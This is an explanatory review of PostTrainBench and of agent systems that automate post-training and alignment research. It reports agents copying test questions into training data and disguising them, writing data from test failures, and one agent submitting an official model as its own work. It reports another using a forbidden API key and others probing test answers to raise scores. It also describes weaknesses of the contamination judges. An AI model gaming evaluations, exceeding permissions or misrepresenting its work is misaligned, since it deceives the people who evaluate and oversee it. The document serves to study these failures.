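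Some agents copied test questions into their own data-preparation scripts, where the questions looked like newly written examples. Opus 4.6 labelled one such passage as containing two exact BFCL questions with the correct answers. In another run, it added the suffix "_custom" to the names of copied HumanEval functions and left the logic, descriptions and tests unchanged. On other benchmarks, copying questions this way should have much the same effect as loading the test set. Practising a few Python functions improves the model somewhat, but far less than one would infer from its score on the target benchmark.

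Contamination can also come from a public dataset. Opus 4.6 trained a model on CodeFeedback-Filtered-Instruction, a collection of programming questions and answers that includes problems derived from HumanEval. The model could still improve quite a lot beyond HumanEval, since most of what it learns from such a collection may be ordinary programming practice. Only the HumanEval score is suspect. But the penalty is the same as for memorising the whole test, so whatever the model really learned doesn't count on the leaderboard.

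### Writing data from test failures

Violations are hardest to judge when no test question enters the training data. Opus 4.6 went through its model's BFCL failures by question number and generated training examples aimed at those failures. Kimi K2.5 read the HealthBench files, worked out how often each theme came up and what the grading criteria rewarded, and wrote training data to match.

Much of this is what a competent engineer does. Suppose a model keeps putting quotation marks around numbers in its function calls. An engineer might write a few hundred exercises with numerical arguments and train the model again. The model would then learn a general rule about function calls, and should do better on any test of them. But if an agent writes twenty variations on question 69, with the same function and slightly different arguments, the model learns to answer question 69. Both approaches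 use test failures to write training data, and they differ only in how general the lesson is.

Studying a model's failures is normally engineering rather than cheating because the engineer uses a set of development questions and keeps the final test for the end. The agents in PostTrainBench had a scoring script that apparently used the final test questions, so they could only study failures on the test. Even if an agent draws only a general lesson from those failures, the score is biased upwards, because the agent has chosen to fix the weaknesses that this particular test exposes. Dwork and colleagues described this problem of adaptive reuse, and here information about the test reaches the model through the training data.

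The written rules can also be interpreted in different ways. The judge's instructions allow an agent to view the test questions as long as it does not train on them, and to train on similar data that do not overlap with the test. Read literally, these rules could allow training on data written after studying the failures. But the judge must treat a case as forbidden if it can't determine whether the data overlap, and Rank and colleagues list writing data this way among the contamination strategies they found.

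Splitting each benchmark in half would remove most of the ambiguity. The agent could study one half of the questions freely, and only the other half would count. The results would be noisier, because there would be fewer scored questions. AIME would have 15, and for a model with a true accuracy of 10%, the standard error would rise from 5.5 points to 7.7.

The effect beyond the benchmark is harder to predict for HealthBench. Rank and colleagues built HealthBench-Easy from conversations whose criteria include completeness, so an agent that reads the criteria may teach its model to include more in every answer. That could help patients, or it could only raise the score. A second health test with different criteria would help show which.

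### A substituted model and a forbidden source of data

In one case, after several failed attempts to fine-tune the base version of Qwen3-1.7B, the agent Kimi K2.5 submitted Alibaba's official instruct model instead of one it had trained. It wrote in its script that it did this because its own attempts "produced garbage output".

This violation would produce high scores on off-target tests. The official model can already hold a conversation, write code and solve arithmetic problems, so it would beat the untrained model on almost all of them, but none of that improvement would be the agent's work. A test of generalisation therefore has to establish where the model came from before measuring what it can do. Otherwise, even a substitution as blatant as this one will appear to show the most transfer.

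GPT-5.1 Codex Max broke a different rule while training Qwen3-4B for creative writing. The agent had an OpenAI API key for the scoring script's judge model and was told not to use it for anything else. About two and a half hours into the run, it acknowledged the restriction and turned to public datasets. After several more hours of garbled output from its models, it used the key to generate training examples with GPT-4o mini. Rank and colleagues think the agent could probably no longer see the restriction by then. Examples from a stronger model might well improve a small model's writing in general, so the gain could be real, but it would not measure how well the agent can do without that help.

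### The judge and the cost of a flag

The judge in the March tests is an AI agent, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 Codex running in Codex CLI. Its instructions describe the code as a student's work and tell it to check whether any benchmark data went into the training and whether the student fine-tuned only the supplied model. The judge records a one-line verdict on each. The instructions include no check for misuse of the OpenAI key, so an agent that misused it could still pass both checks.

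The judge works from the run's code, and several of the known cases were easy to recognise because the agent had described the violation in a comment. An agent that copied the same questions without such a comment would be harder to catch, so a clean record such as Gemini 3.1 Pro's is good evidence that the agent did nothing obvious, but somewhat weaker evidence that its data were clean. Testing the trained model on reworded questions would be a useful second check, since a model that has memorised the answers should do much worse on them than on the originals.

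False positives and false negatives can both change the leaderboard. Each run counts for a twelfth of an agent's average on a benchmark if there are three repetitions, and a quarter if there is one. If the judge wrongly flags a BFCL run that scored 90%, the agent's overall score drops by about 0.55 points with three repetitions and by 1.65 with one. In March, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2 were only 0.2 points apart.

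A missed violation can distort an agent's score more, especially on AIME, which has the largest weight. A model that had memorised the 30 AIME problems and scored 90% would add about 1.7 points to the overall score of an agent with three repetitions, and 5 points for an agent with one. This evidently did not happen in March, because no agent averaged more than 5.0% on AIME, and a single such run would have brought even a 12-run average to at least 7.5%.

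The penalty is mild. An agent whose training has failed may have only a model that scores zero to submit. If it substitutes an official model and the judge notices, the penalty score can still be higher than zero, so Kimi K2.5 may have lost nothing by its substitution. The agents' instructions do not mention the penalty, so there is no reason to think it influenced their decisions, but it does affect how to interpret a low score. On the benchmark's website, Rank and colleagues also enter the base score when an agent submits no model or the evaluation fails. GLM 4.7, for example, matches the untrained models exactly on five of the seven benchmarks. The averages alone can't show whether it broke the rules, failed to produce a working model or achieved no improvement.

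### Versions 1.1 and 1.2

The benchmark changed twice in the second half of 2026. Version 1.1, dated 28 July, brought stricter rules, and the maintainers repeated older runs or removed them. Otherwise, an agent tested under the looser rules would have kept an advantage over its successors. Because the rules changed, the rise from Claude Sonnet 4.5's 9.9% to the scores of summer 2026 reflects both better agents and different rules. Test conditions had already begun to vary in the spring, when the leaderboard added separate entries for GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 in which a person prompted the agent to continue each time it stopped early.

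Version 1.2, dated 30 September, dropped BFCL, corrected the scoring of HumanEval, and introduced up to five evaluation seeds per model. It also replaced the single verdict on contamination with a majority vote of three judges.

A seed fixes the random choices a model makes when it samples its answers, so testing with several seeds and averaging the scores removes some of the luck. This addresses a weakness that *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) found in mathematics tests. How much averaging helps depends on the model. If a model has a 10% chance of solving each AIME problem each time it tries, five seeds reduce the standard error from 5.5 points to 2.4. If it always solves the same three problems and never the others, extra seeds make no difference, and in either case they don't remove the selection effect.

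The majority vote helps most against occasional mistakes. If each judge wrongly flags a clean run 10% of the time, and the judges err independently, a majority of three does so only 2.8% of the time. The gain is smaller for violations that are hard to see. If each judge misses 30% of them, the majority still misses about 22%. Judges reading the same code will also tend to overlook the same things, such as a HumanEval problem inside a public dataset, and voting can't correct a mistake that all three make.

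With these changes, a high target score on version 1.2 is less likely than the same score in March to come from memorised questions, a scoring error or a lucky sample. But the changes add no tests beyond the target benchmark, so a model could have clean training data, three favourable verdicts and a stable result over five seeds, and still be worse than the untrained model at everything else.

### Scores with and without BFCL

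Removing a benchmark can rearrange a leaderboard even if no model has changed. If A is an agent's average over seven benchmarks, b is its BFCL score and 0.0746 is BFCL's published weight, its average over the other six is

(A − 0.0746 × b) ÷ (1 − 0.0746).

An agent's average, A, changes by about 0.08 × (A − b), where b is its BFCL score, so the agent loses about one point for every 12 points by which b exceeds A. The table shows this change for the March results.

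| | BFCL | Average with BFCL | Average without BFCL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 75.9 | 23.2 | 18.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.8 | 21.6 | 18.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 52.5 | 21.4 | 18.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 31.1 | 20.2 | 19.4 |
| GPT-5.1 Codex Max | 30.8 | 19.7 | 18.8 |
| Few-shot baseline | 1.7 | 18.1 | 19.4 |
| Official instruct models | 85.0 | 51.1 | 48.4 |

Removing BFCL narrows the gap between the top five agents from 3.5 points to 1.1, which is less than the usual variation between repeated runs, and moves GPT-5.4 from fourth place to first. Most of the apparent difference between the leading agents in March came from how reliably they could teach a model to write function calls.

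The same calculation shows that most of the autumn fall in GPT-5.6 Sol's reported average came from dropping BFCL rather than from the stricter checks. Sol's average fell from 36.2% to 31.0% between versions, while that of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 rose slightly, from 35.0% to 35.7%. Without BFCL, Sol's earlier average would have been about 31.5%, which corresponds to a BFCL score of about 95%. Dropping the benchmark therefore accounts for 4.7 of the 5.2 points. The remaining half-point is too small to attribute to any one cause, because the scoring of HumanEval, the number of seeds and the judging changed at the same time.

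The rise in Opus 5's score to 35.7% is harder to explain. If removing BFCL were the only change, Opus 5 must have averaged about 26% on BFCL, far below Opus 4.6. That is possible if many of its BFCL runs failed or were penalized. Otherwise, its scores on the other benchmarks must have risen. For example, if it had averaged 90% on BFCL, removing BFCL would have left its score at 30.6%, and the other changes would have had to add about 5 points.

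The newer agents' gains no longer depend on function calls. On the six benchmarks that don't test function calls, the March agents at best matched the few-shot baseline. By the end of September, Sol was more than 11 points above that baseline and Opus 5 more than 16. Opus 5 had also closed about two-thirds of the gap between the untrained models, which scored 8.0%, and the official ones. These September comparisons assume that the corrected HumanEval scoring has not moved the baseline much.

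## How scores rose: distillation and purpose-built training agents

By November 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 had reportedly scored 43.8% on version 1.2 of PostTrainBench, about eight points above Opus 5's score at the end of September. The official instruct models average about 48.4% without BFCL. If the corrected HumanEval scoring has not changed that average much, Opus 5.5 has closed almost nine-tenths of the gap between the untrained models and the official ones. Rank and colleagues warn against comparing the agents' results directly with the official models', because the developers' own training usually goes well beyond ten hours on one processor.

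Format alone no longer explains the gains, at least for the strongest base model. In the leaderboard results that *TrainExplorer* reproduces, GPT-5.6 Sol brought Qwen3-4B to 82.6% on HumanEval, and Claude Opus 4.8 brought it to 89.9% on GSM8K. Both scores are about 15 points above what the same model reaches with worked examples and no training. A better prompt might have recovered some of that difference, but probably not all of it. Qwen3-4B still fell well short of Alibaba's official version overall, averaging 41.2% after training by Sol against 63.8%. (The 36.5% and 44.8% given earlier for this model in fact belong to SmolLM3-3B.)

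Scores rose partly because agents have learned to use the outputs of stronger models as training data, and because researchers have built systems that organise the agents' work.

### How distillation works

Suppose an agent is training a small model, the student, to solve competition mathematics problems. It first needs problems, preferably with known answers and no overlap with the target benchmark. A stronger model, the teacher, writes a full solution to each problem, often several. The agent discards solutions with a wrong final answer and converts the rest to the chat markup used in the final test. It then trains the student on them with supervised fine-tuning, which raises the probability the student assigns to each token the teacher wrote, given the tokens before it. The agent can often skip collecting problems and generating solutions, because other people have published large collections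 of teacher solutions.

If x is a problem and y is a solution made up of tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, the training loss for that solution is

L = −Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁),

where p is the student's probability. If the agent keeps all of the teacher's solutions, the average loss equals H(q) + KL(q‖p). Here q is the teacher's distribution over solutions, H(q) is its entropy, which training can't change, and KL(q‖p) measures how far the student's distribution is from the teacher's. That last term reaches zero only when the student behaves exactly like the teacher. Plain imitation therefore aims at the teacher's level, and a small student will usually stop some way below it.

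Filtering the teacher's solutions could in principle let the student become more accurate than the teacher. If the teacher solves a problem in six attempts out of ten and the agent keeps only those six, the student trains only on correct solutions to that problem. But problems the teacher never solves drop out of the data, so the student can't learn from them.

Distillation can produce any kind of gain described earlier, from a better answer format to a broader skill, depending on which problems the agent collects. If those problems include test questions, the teacher's solutions contaminate the data just as the original answers would.

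Human developers also use distillation on models of this size. Alibaba trained its smallest official Qwen3 models on the outputs of its larger ones, so the official scores that agents try to match come partly from distillation.

### What the run records suggest

In June 2026, the machine-learning researcher Shashwat Goel reviewed the public records of PostTrainBench runs. He concluded that Opus 4.8's jump came from training on the outputs of models from two Chinese developers, DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 and Z.ai's GLM models. He inferred that scores will keep rising as better teacher models appear.

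The benchmark scores fit his reading. Opus 4.8 averaged 32.9% on the original seven benchmarks, up from 28.6% for its predecessor, Opus 4.7. The improvement was larger without BFCL, on which Opus 4.8 did much worse. The average on the other six rose from 24.7% to 31.8%. The largest improvements were in creative writing, from 19.6% to 36.1%, and in health conversations, from 17.8% to 31.7%. These two account for about three-fifths of the points Opus 4.8 gained, not counting its loss on BFCL. In both, another model grades long, open-ended answers, so a student that imitates a strong assistant's thorough replies should do well. The score in competition mathematics, where a reasoning model's worked solutions ought to help most, rose from 6.4% to 10.8%.

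This pattern does not prove that good teachers caused the gains, since a more careful agent could have made similar gains by filtering the same data better. Using good teachers also did not always lead to a better model. Opus 4.8 beat Opus 4.7 on three of the four base models but scored slightly lower on the smallest, Qwen3-1.7B.

If Goel is right, a PostTrainBench score depends on both the agent's skill and what other developers have released. An agent whose skill stayed the same would still score higher each year, because it could download better outputs. This matters to anyone who uses the leaderboard to measure progress in AI research. Running one agent twice, once with teacher data from before 2026 and once with everything available, would show how much of the rise comes from newer teacher data. Giving several agents the same fixed set of teacher data would show how much they differ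 in skill.

In distillation, the agent still has to find suitable outputs among thousands of datasets, judge their quality, remove overlap with the test and fit the training into ten hours. Doing this takes skill in selection and engineering, but it doesn't show whether the agent could improve a model when no better model exists to copy.

An agent that writes training examples into a script is also distilling itself into the student, so a stronger agent may produce better data even if its judgement about training is no better than a weaker agent's.

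### TrainExplorer: a library of methods and one change at a time

*TrainExplorer* (November 2026) starts from two weaknesses in how agents work. They tend to settle on a familiar method and then only adjust it, and they often change several things at once. For example, an agent might add worked reasoning to its data and switch on a faster way of packing examples together in the same experiment. If the score then rises by three points, the agent can't tell how much each change contributed.

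To counter the first weakness, the system has a library built from more than 300 research papers on datasets and training methods. A planning agent reads short summaries, opens the entries that look relevant and lists candidate strategies for the task. Three other agents then work in a loop. One proposes a change to an earlier pipeline, another writes and runs the code, and a critic compares the new model with the one it came from. Each experiment changes only one component, such as the data filter or the training method. Between consecutive training runs, TrainExplorer changed its training objective or data source 37.5% of the time, compared with 9.5% for Claude Code.

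All four agents use GLM-5.2 in a scaffold based on Claude Code. TrainExplorer averaged 39.0% on the original seven benchmarks, compared with 31.7% for ordinary Claude Code with GLM-5.2, so the difference can't come from a more capable model. Better teachers are also an unlikely explanation if both systems had the same access to public data, although TrainExplorer may have found better datasets through the library.

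BFCL again accounts for a large part of the result, contributing 3.3 of the 7.3 points between TrainExplorer and Claude Code. TrainExplorer averaged 92.0% on it and Claude Code 47.9%. Claude Code's BFCL scores for the four base models were 94%, 31.7%, 31% and 35%. Each of the three low scores matches the average of one run at about 94% and two at the untrained model's score. Failed and penalised runs receive the untrained model's score, so Claude Code probably trained excellent function callers in half of its runs and got no credit for the other half. TrainExplorer describes no contamination audit of its own runs, so it is hard to know whether it would have kept all of its 92% under one.

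The table compares results with and without BFCL, using the published weights.

| System | Agent's model | Average with BFCL | Average without BFCL |
|---|---|---|---|
| TrainExplorer | GLM-5.2 | 39.0 | 34.8 |
| Codex CLI | GPT-5.6 Sol | 36.2 | 31.5 |
| ANDES | GLM-4.7 | 33.4 | 29.2 |
| Claude Code | Claude Opus 4.8 | 32.9 | 31.8 |
| Meta-Train | GLM-5.2 | 32.9 | 29.8 |
| Claude Code | Kimi K3 | 32.0 | 33.8 |
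| Claude Code | GLM-5.2 | 31.7 | 30.4 |
| AutoTrainess | GPT-5.4 | 26.9 | 21.3 |
| Few-shot baseline | none | 18.1 | 19.4 |
| Official instruct models | none | 51.1 | 48.4 |

Without BFCL, TrainExplorer's lead over Claude Code with the same model shrinks to 4.4 points, and Kimi K3 in plain Claude Code comes within about one point of TrainExplorer. For comparison, the TrainExplorer team also built Meta-Train, a simpler loop of proposing, training and evaluating. It falls slightly behind plain Claude Code.

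An ablation, which removed one part of the system at a time, suggests that the two ideas work only together. On Qwen3-1.7B, the full system averaged 37.8%, compared with 34.2% without the rule of one change per experiment and 32.5% without the library. Plain Claude Code with GLM-5.2 averaged 33.0%, so controlled experiments gave no advantage over it when the agent had no library and could test only its own ideas. The evidence comes from one base model, and differences of about a point could easily be noise.

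### Choosing on the evaluator

TrainExplorer's stated objective is to return the candidate that scores highest on a fixed evaluator, and it has no separate development set. Besides the overall score, its critic compares the two models' answers to individual evaluation questions. Its findings shape the next experiment, so much information about the test reaches the training.

The researchers reduce one source of luck by testing the chosen model three more times on the full evaluation set and reporting the mean. Their AIME results show why this is necessary. In one plot, TrainExplorer's best AIME score rises from 13.3% after five hours to 33.3% after ten, yet no base model's final AIME score is above 26.7%. If the plot and the final scores come from the same runs, the model lost at least two of its ten correct answers (out of 30) on retesting. The best score so far can never fall, so repeated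 attempts alone should produce some late "improvement" on a 30-question test.

Retesting doesn't remove the rest of the selection effect. If the researchers had kept some questions out of the search, the comparison with Claude Code would have shown whether the extra structure produced better models or a closer fit to the evaluator.

TrainExplorer beat Claude Code with GLM-5.2 on all four base models, by 4.7 to 10.7 points, which is reasonable evidence that the system is useful for different small models. But it started a new search for each pair of model and benchmark, so the result is about how well the system trains models rather than about any one recipe or trained model. The researchers did not test any trained model on benchmarks other than its target, and they name larger models and general-purpose post-training as open questions.

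### AutoTrainess: written guidance for the agent

Yu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *AutoTrainess*, observed that strong coding agents make basic training mistakes, such as using the wrong chat markup or packing examples together incorrectly. They therefore gave the agent instructions and tools based on the habits of human engineers. The agent must inspect the benchmark's scoring script before choosing a data format, train with one fixed software package, test each model in a standard way and log every experiment.

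The guidance raised the average from 23.2% to 26.9% with GPT-5.4 in Codex CLI, from 19.7% to 23.4% with the same model in OpenCode, and from 12.1% to 19.6% with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a weaker agent. Across these three agents and four base models, it improved 10 of the 12 averages. The other two, both for Gemma-3-4B, fell by about one point.

The first of these gains is not much larger than the variation in GPT-5.4's reported scores without the guidance. GPT-5.4 in Codex CLI averaged 23.2% in Yu and colleagues' tests, 20.2% in the March results and 19.0% in the leaderboard results reproduced in *TrainExplorer*. Hardware may explain some of the difference, since Yu and colleagues used an Nvidia H20 rather than an H100. The consistency of the gains across agents is therefore better evidence than the size of any one gain.

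Much of AutoTrainess's score also comes from function calling. Its models averaged 96.8% on BFCL but only 21.3% on the other six benchmarks, two points above the few-shot baseline. The guidance seems to have made the agent far more reliable on the easiest benchmark without making it much better on the hard ones.

On Qwen3-4B, agents given most of the guidance did worse than an agent given none. The full system scored 32.6% and the agent with no guidance scored 26.7%. Removing only the training instructions lowered the full system's score to 20.2%, and removing only the evaluation instructions or only the logging instructions lowered it to about 24%. The parts of the guidance may depend on one another. For example, the evaluation tools may look for a model in the place where the training tools would have saved it. Scores may also vary by several points between runs, which could explain some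 of these differences.

Yu and colleagues also recorded what the agents did in each round and whether the score improved. The score improved in 8 of 26 cases after agents chose data similar to the benchmark, and in 7 of 31 after they changed the chat markup. It improved in 1 of 35 after preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. Yu and colleagues conclude that most gains came from matching the benchmark and correcting specific errors. The counts are small, and the timing biases the comparison towards that conclusion. Agents mostly fixed the markup and chose their first data in the first two hours, when scores are easiest to raise, and tried preference training later.

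For health conversations, for instance, the agent used its test results to write extra examples of the kinds it had handled badly, including travel advice and instructions for medical procedures. For creative writing, it moved from a broad mix of texts to long exercises in rewriting prompts, because those resembled the benchmark. The evaluation tool encouraged this by showing the agent, after each round, 15 randomly chosen questions from the set used for the final score, with the target answers beside the model's own.

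Yu and colleagues write that AutoTrainess generalises, meaning that the same guidance helps different agents in different scaffolds, and their experiments support this. They also vary the base model, but they score each trained model only on its target benchmark, so they don't measure transfer to other tasks. When an agent succeeds by imitating the benchmark's style, there is some reason to expect a low transfer ratio.

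### ANDES: a tool for writing training data

Zhao, Ye and colleagues took a narrower approach in 2026 with ANDES, which gives the trainer agent a tool for producing synthetic data. According to *TrainExplorer*, the tool maintains a branching map of topics and situations, called a world tree, and uses it to generate varied examples for the skill the agent is teaching. It then sends the agent a report on the data, and the agent adjusts its next request.

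ANDES averaged 33.4% with GLM-4.7, which had been one of the weakest agents on the leaderboard. Wizwand's *General Reasoning Average on PostTrainBench*, a page on a site that collects benchmark results, lists about 20% for GLM-4.7 without ANDES and 31.9% with it. Those figures appear to be for SmolLM3-3B alone, since they match that model's scores elsewhere. The gain of nearly 12 points on one base model is larger than any gain AutoTrainess achieved with GPT-5.4.

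If one tool, ANDES, can lift a weak agent above Opus 4.8, at least when BFCL is counted, much of a PostTrainBench score must depend on the training data. This fits Goel's account, because synthetic data normally come from a language model, and training on them is then a form of distillation. ANDES would still contribute by choosing what the teacher writes about. Varied topics should also help the gains transfer to other tasks. But the published comparison, which covers four base models, again tests each model only on the target benchmark, so the effect on other tasks is unknown.

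### What people conclude from rising scores

When PostTrainBench appeared, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark asked in issue 449 of his newsletter, *Import AI*, whether agents could do the technical work of post-training, and answered "yes, but not as well as humans". By issue 455, in May 2026, he was treating rising scores of this kind as evidence that AI research is becoming automated.

Post-training is a central part of AI development, and the agents do all of it here, from finding data to submitting a working model. The best average score has risen from 9.9% to more than 40% across agents released about a year apart, though the rules changed in between. Most human post-training consists of choosing data, fixing broken code and running more experiments. If agents can do that work, they can take over much of what a research team does without inventing new methods. TrainExplorer and AutoTrainess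 also suggest that better organisation alone can improve existing agents.

Distillation is the main reason to doubt that PostTrainBench demonstrates self-improvement, and it is a strong one. An agent that trains a four-billion-parameter model on R1's solutions moves an existing ability into a smaller model. The laboratory with the world's best model has no better one to copy, and automated research matters most at that point. Distillation is a weaker objection to the claim that agents can do much of the post-training work. Frontier developers distil their own specialist models into general ones, as Lambert describes, and that takes engineering. But they also have to create the specialists, which requires methods such as reinforcement learning that most agents in the March results never tried.

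A version of the benchmark that banned the outputs of stronger models would address the disagreement. Agents could still use text written by people and the student's own attempts, filtered by a program that checks the answers. If scores kept rising under that rule, Clark's conclusion would be much better supported. In AutoTrainess, training on filtered answers, including the student's own, was followed by an improvement in 4 of 19 cases. Agents can therefore already make some use of such methods, but these results don't show how far they could get with them alone.

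An OpenAI employee who posts under the name roon drew a more commercial conclusion in July 2026, that specialised models will become cheap. PostTrainBench supports this more directly, since runs costing a few tens of dollars have produced small models that beat the developers' own releases on BFCL. A company with one repetitive task doesn't need its model to do anything else, and it may not care whether the model learned the task from R1 or through reinforcement learning.

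Distillation adds conditions to roon's claim more than it contradicts it. A teacher model must already do the task well, and its developer must allow its outputs to be used for training. The company could have used the teacher directly, so all it gains is a lower running cost. Distillation offers little for a task that no current model can do. The company also needs a reliable way to score the student. If it gives an agent 150 test cases and asks for a high score, it may get a model that has adapted to those cases but fails on customers' requests the following month. For this reason, later proposals would use customised models as a test.

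Lambert sees the opposite trend in costs at the frontier, where he says complete post-training is quickly becoming less accessible because of the resources it requires, much as pretraining had by early 2023. Both trends can be real, because making one model good at everything is a different task from training a small model to write function calls, and its cost is rising while the cost of the smaller task falls each year.

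## Automated alignment researchers: testing an agent's training methods on new tasks and larger models

In two 2026 studies, Anthropic researchers let Claude agents search for training methods, then tested the methods they found on data and models not used in the search. Both studies concern alignment, the work of making a model behave as people intend, and Anthropic calls the agents automated alignment researchers.

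### Learning from a weaker teacher

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (April), Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave agents the problem of weak-to-strong supervision, in which a strong model learns from a weaker model's labels. This reverses ordinary distillation, where the stronger model is the teacher. People may later face a larger version of this problem when they have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves.

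The teacher was Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat, which has half a billion parameters, and the student was the base model Qwen3-4B. The main task is to pick the better of two replies to a request. The teacher's labels contain many mistakes, and a student that imitates them faithfully will learn those too. A good training method makes the student more accurate than the labels.

Wen and colleagues score a method by the performance gap recovered (PGR):

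PGR = (student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) ÷ (accuracy of a student trained on correct labels − teacher's accuracy).

Suppose the teacher is right 60% of the time and the student would reach 80% if trained on correct labels. A student that reaches 70% when trained on the teacher's labels has recovered half the gap, so its PGR is 0.5. A student that does worse than its teacher has a negative PGR.

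Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine agents based on Claude Opus 4.6, which shared their findings and code, reached 0.97 in five days at a cost of about $18,000. In the example above, a PGR of 0.23 corresponds to 64.6% and a PGR of 0.97 to 79.4%.

The 0.97 figure is probably somewhat too high. The agents never saw the correct labels, but they could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked, so the test set was in effect a validation set, as Wen and colleagues concede. In an extreme case, an agent trained with many random seeds, kept the model that happened to score best and used it to train the next one. Agents also worked out individual test answers by changing one prediction and checking whether the score rose. Anthropic reports that it disqualified entries that gamed the set-up, but that does not remove the bias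 from selecting models and methods by their test scores.

### Two methods on new data

In a better test, the researchers chose two methods developed on the chat data and applied them to mathematics and coding, where the model has to judge whether a solution is correct. They allowed themselves to adjust settings such as the learning rate, but not to add or remove any part of a method.

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the best method kept nearly all of its effect on mathematics (a PGR of 0.94) and about half on coding (0.47). Its coding score was still twice that of the human-tuned methods. The second method scored 0.75 on mathematics but made coding performance worse. Wen and colleagues explain that this method relied heavily on the student's own answers before training, and the student, Qwen3-4B, was much worse at judging code than mathematics.

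These results are about the training methods, because the researchers trained a new student on each dataset. Nobody tested whether a student trained to choose between chat replies had also become better at checking mathematics. With two methods and two new datasets, the results show that a method can transfer but give little idea of how often it will.

The study also shows that a held-out test can fail to expose a trick. In the mathematics data, the most common answer to a problem was usually correct, so an agent could score well by choosing it and ignoring the teacher. Tricks of this kind also worked on a second mathematics test, because its problems had the same pattern even though they came from a different source. Wen and colleagues therefore kept mathematics and coding out of the agents' main search and used them only to test methods found on chat data.

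### The attempt on a production model

The researchers then tried one of the agents' methods on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's training systems and data on which replies people find helpful. The method corrects the weak teacher's labels before the strong model learns from them. It measures which of two replies the strong model prefers before any training, and by how much. It also estimates how often the teacher is wrong on each kind of example, then uses Bayes' rule to combine the two into a corrected label.

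Suppose the teacher labels reply A as better and is right 70% of the time on such examples. If the strong model gives reply B an 80% chance of being better, the combined probability of B is 63%, and the method changes the label to B. If the strong model gives B only 52%, the combined probability of A is still 68%, and the method keeps the teacher's label. The method can therefore correct the teacher's mistakes only where the strong model assigns a high probability to the other reply.

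On the production data, Sonnet 4's leanings were too weak to correct much. The best version improved the held-out score by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. Wen and colleagues suspect the problem was how they asked the model, since they made it choose A or B in a single token without reasoning first. The model, the data and the training systems all changed at once, so the failure can't be attributed to size alone.

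The production trial also tested only one method, once. In its summary, Anthropic calls this the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues call it one of the top ideas and list its PGR as 0.78, so the method that scored 0.97 may never have had a production trial.

A method that works on a small open model can also fail on a larger one because the larger model doesn't have the problem the method fixes, such as agreeing with a user's mistakes, or because the developer's existing training already fixes it. Searching on a small model can also favour methods that suit small models. In the April study, ideas based on reinforcement learning or on examples in the prompt mostly failed because the models were too weak to benefit. An agent that searches on a small model will drop such ideas, even if they would have worked best on a large one.

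Anthropic concluded that agents tend to exploit opportunities specific to the models and data they are given, and suggested letting them test each method on several domains while they are still searching for one that works.

### Ten failures, each with several benchmarks

The next study followed that advice. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, had agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 train small models to stop misbehaving in ten specific ways. (An earlier Anthropic agent, which Zhang, Sleight and Benton (2026), in *A3*, describe, also fine-tuned models against failures of this kind.)

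Five agents worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. They had a survey of published methods, web search, and a shared forum where they could see one another's code and scores. For each attempt, an agent first wrote a short paper describing its method, then trained the model for about 30 minutes on one Nvidia H200 processor. The agents knew which three to five benchmarks they had to improve, but they never saw a test question, and a separate program scored each attempt.

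A Claude monitor read the code before each run and rejected any method that used benchmark data, or text written by the agent or a larger model. The agents mostly used templates, public datasets and the trained model's own outputs. A similar ban on stronger models' outputs would make PostTrainBench scores easier to interpret.

The starting models had between 2 and 7 billion parameters. Their developers had already post-trained them for chat, so learning to answer in the right format can explain much less of any improvement here than in PostTrainBench. For each failure, Chen and colleagues chose the model with the most room to improve.

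| Target failure | Model trained | Gap closed on target benchmarks | Held-out benchmark | Larger model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy: giving in to a user's stated belief | Qwen3.5-2B | 26% | SYCON-Bench | Qwen, 4B |
| Jailbreaks: obeying a disguised harmful request | Phi-4-mini | 67% | StrongREJECT | Olmo, 7B |
| Prompt injection: obeying instructions hidden in data | Qwen3.5-2B | 79% | InjecAgent | Qwen, 4B |
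| Power seeking: covert or harmful acts for advantage | Llama-3.2-3B | 41% | New games from MACHIAVELLI | Phi, 14B |
| Deception: saying what it knows to be false | Gemma-2-2B | 82% | DeceptionBench | Gemma, 9B |
| Hallucination: claims that a source does not support | Llama-3.2-3B | 40% | SummEdits | Llama, 8B |
| Social bias: writing differently about different groups | Olmo-3-7B | 60% | Scenes with new occupations | Phi, 14B |
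| Privacy violation: revealing personal information | Phi-4-mini | 57% | European privacy-law questions | Phi, 14B |
| Reward hacking: exploiting a measure of success | Qwen3.5-2B | 96% | Reward against ethics in MACHIAVELLI | Qwen, 4B |
| Concealing uncertainty: answering without signalling doubt | Olmo-3-7B | 39% | Science questions from SciQ | Phi, 14B |

The third column shows how far the best method moved the model from its starting score towards a perfect one. On a single benchmark, the share closed is

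(score after training − starting score) ÷ (1 − starting score).

The agents' overall score is the geometric mean of these shares over the target benchmarks. A method that closes 60% of the gap on two benchmarks and 1% on a third has an ordinary average of 40% but a geometric mean of 15%. If any benchmark fails to improve, the overall score is zero, so an agent can't succeed by solving only one benchmark.

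Gemma-2-2B answers many simple factual questions correctly but will contradict those answers when a user offers it a tip or gives it a false statement to continue. In the winning method for deception, the agent had Gemma answer plain questions, then trained it to give the same answers under pressure. Training only on false statements might have taught Gemma to contradict every statement, so the agent paired each false statement with a true one worded the same way. Gemma's response then had to depend on whether the statement was true.

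When there was no stronger teacher to copy, the choice of training method mattered a lot. In one set of sycophancy runs, agents limited to plain supervised fine-tuning closed at most 6% of the gap, whatever data they used. Allowing self-distillation, in which a frozen copy of the same model acts as the teacher, raised this to 18.7%, and allowing every method raised it to 26.4%. In PostTrainBench, by contrast, better data seems to have driven much of the recent progress. The sycophancy result comes from one run per condition on one model, and Chen and colleagues did not repeat the held-out tests for it.

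### How far the trained models' gains carried

For all ten failures, the top method on the leaderboard also improved the model's score on a benchmark that the agents had never seen. If each score had been equally likely to rise or fall, the chance of all ten rising would have been about one in a thousand.

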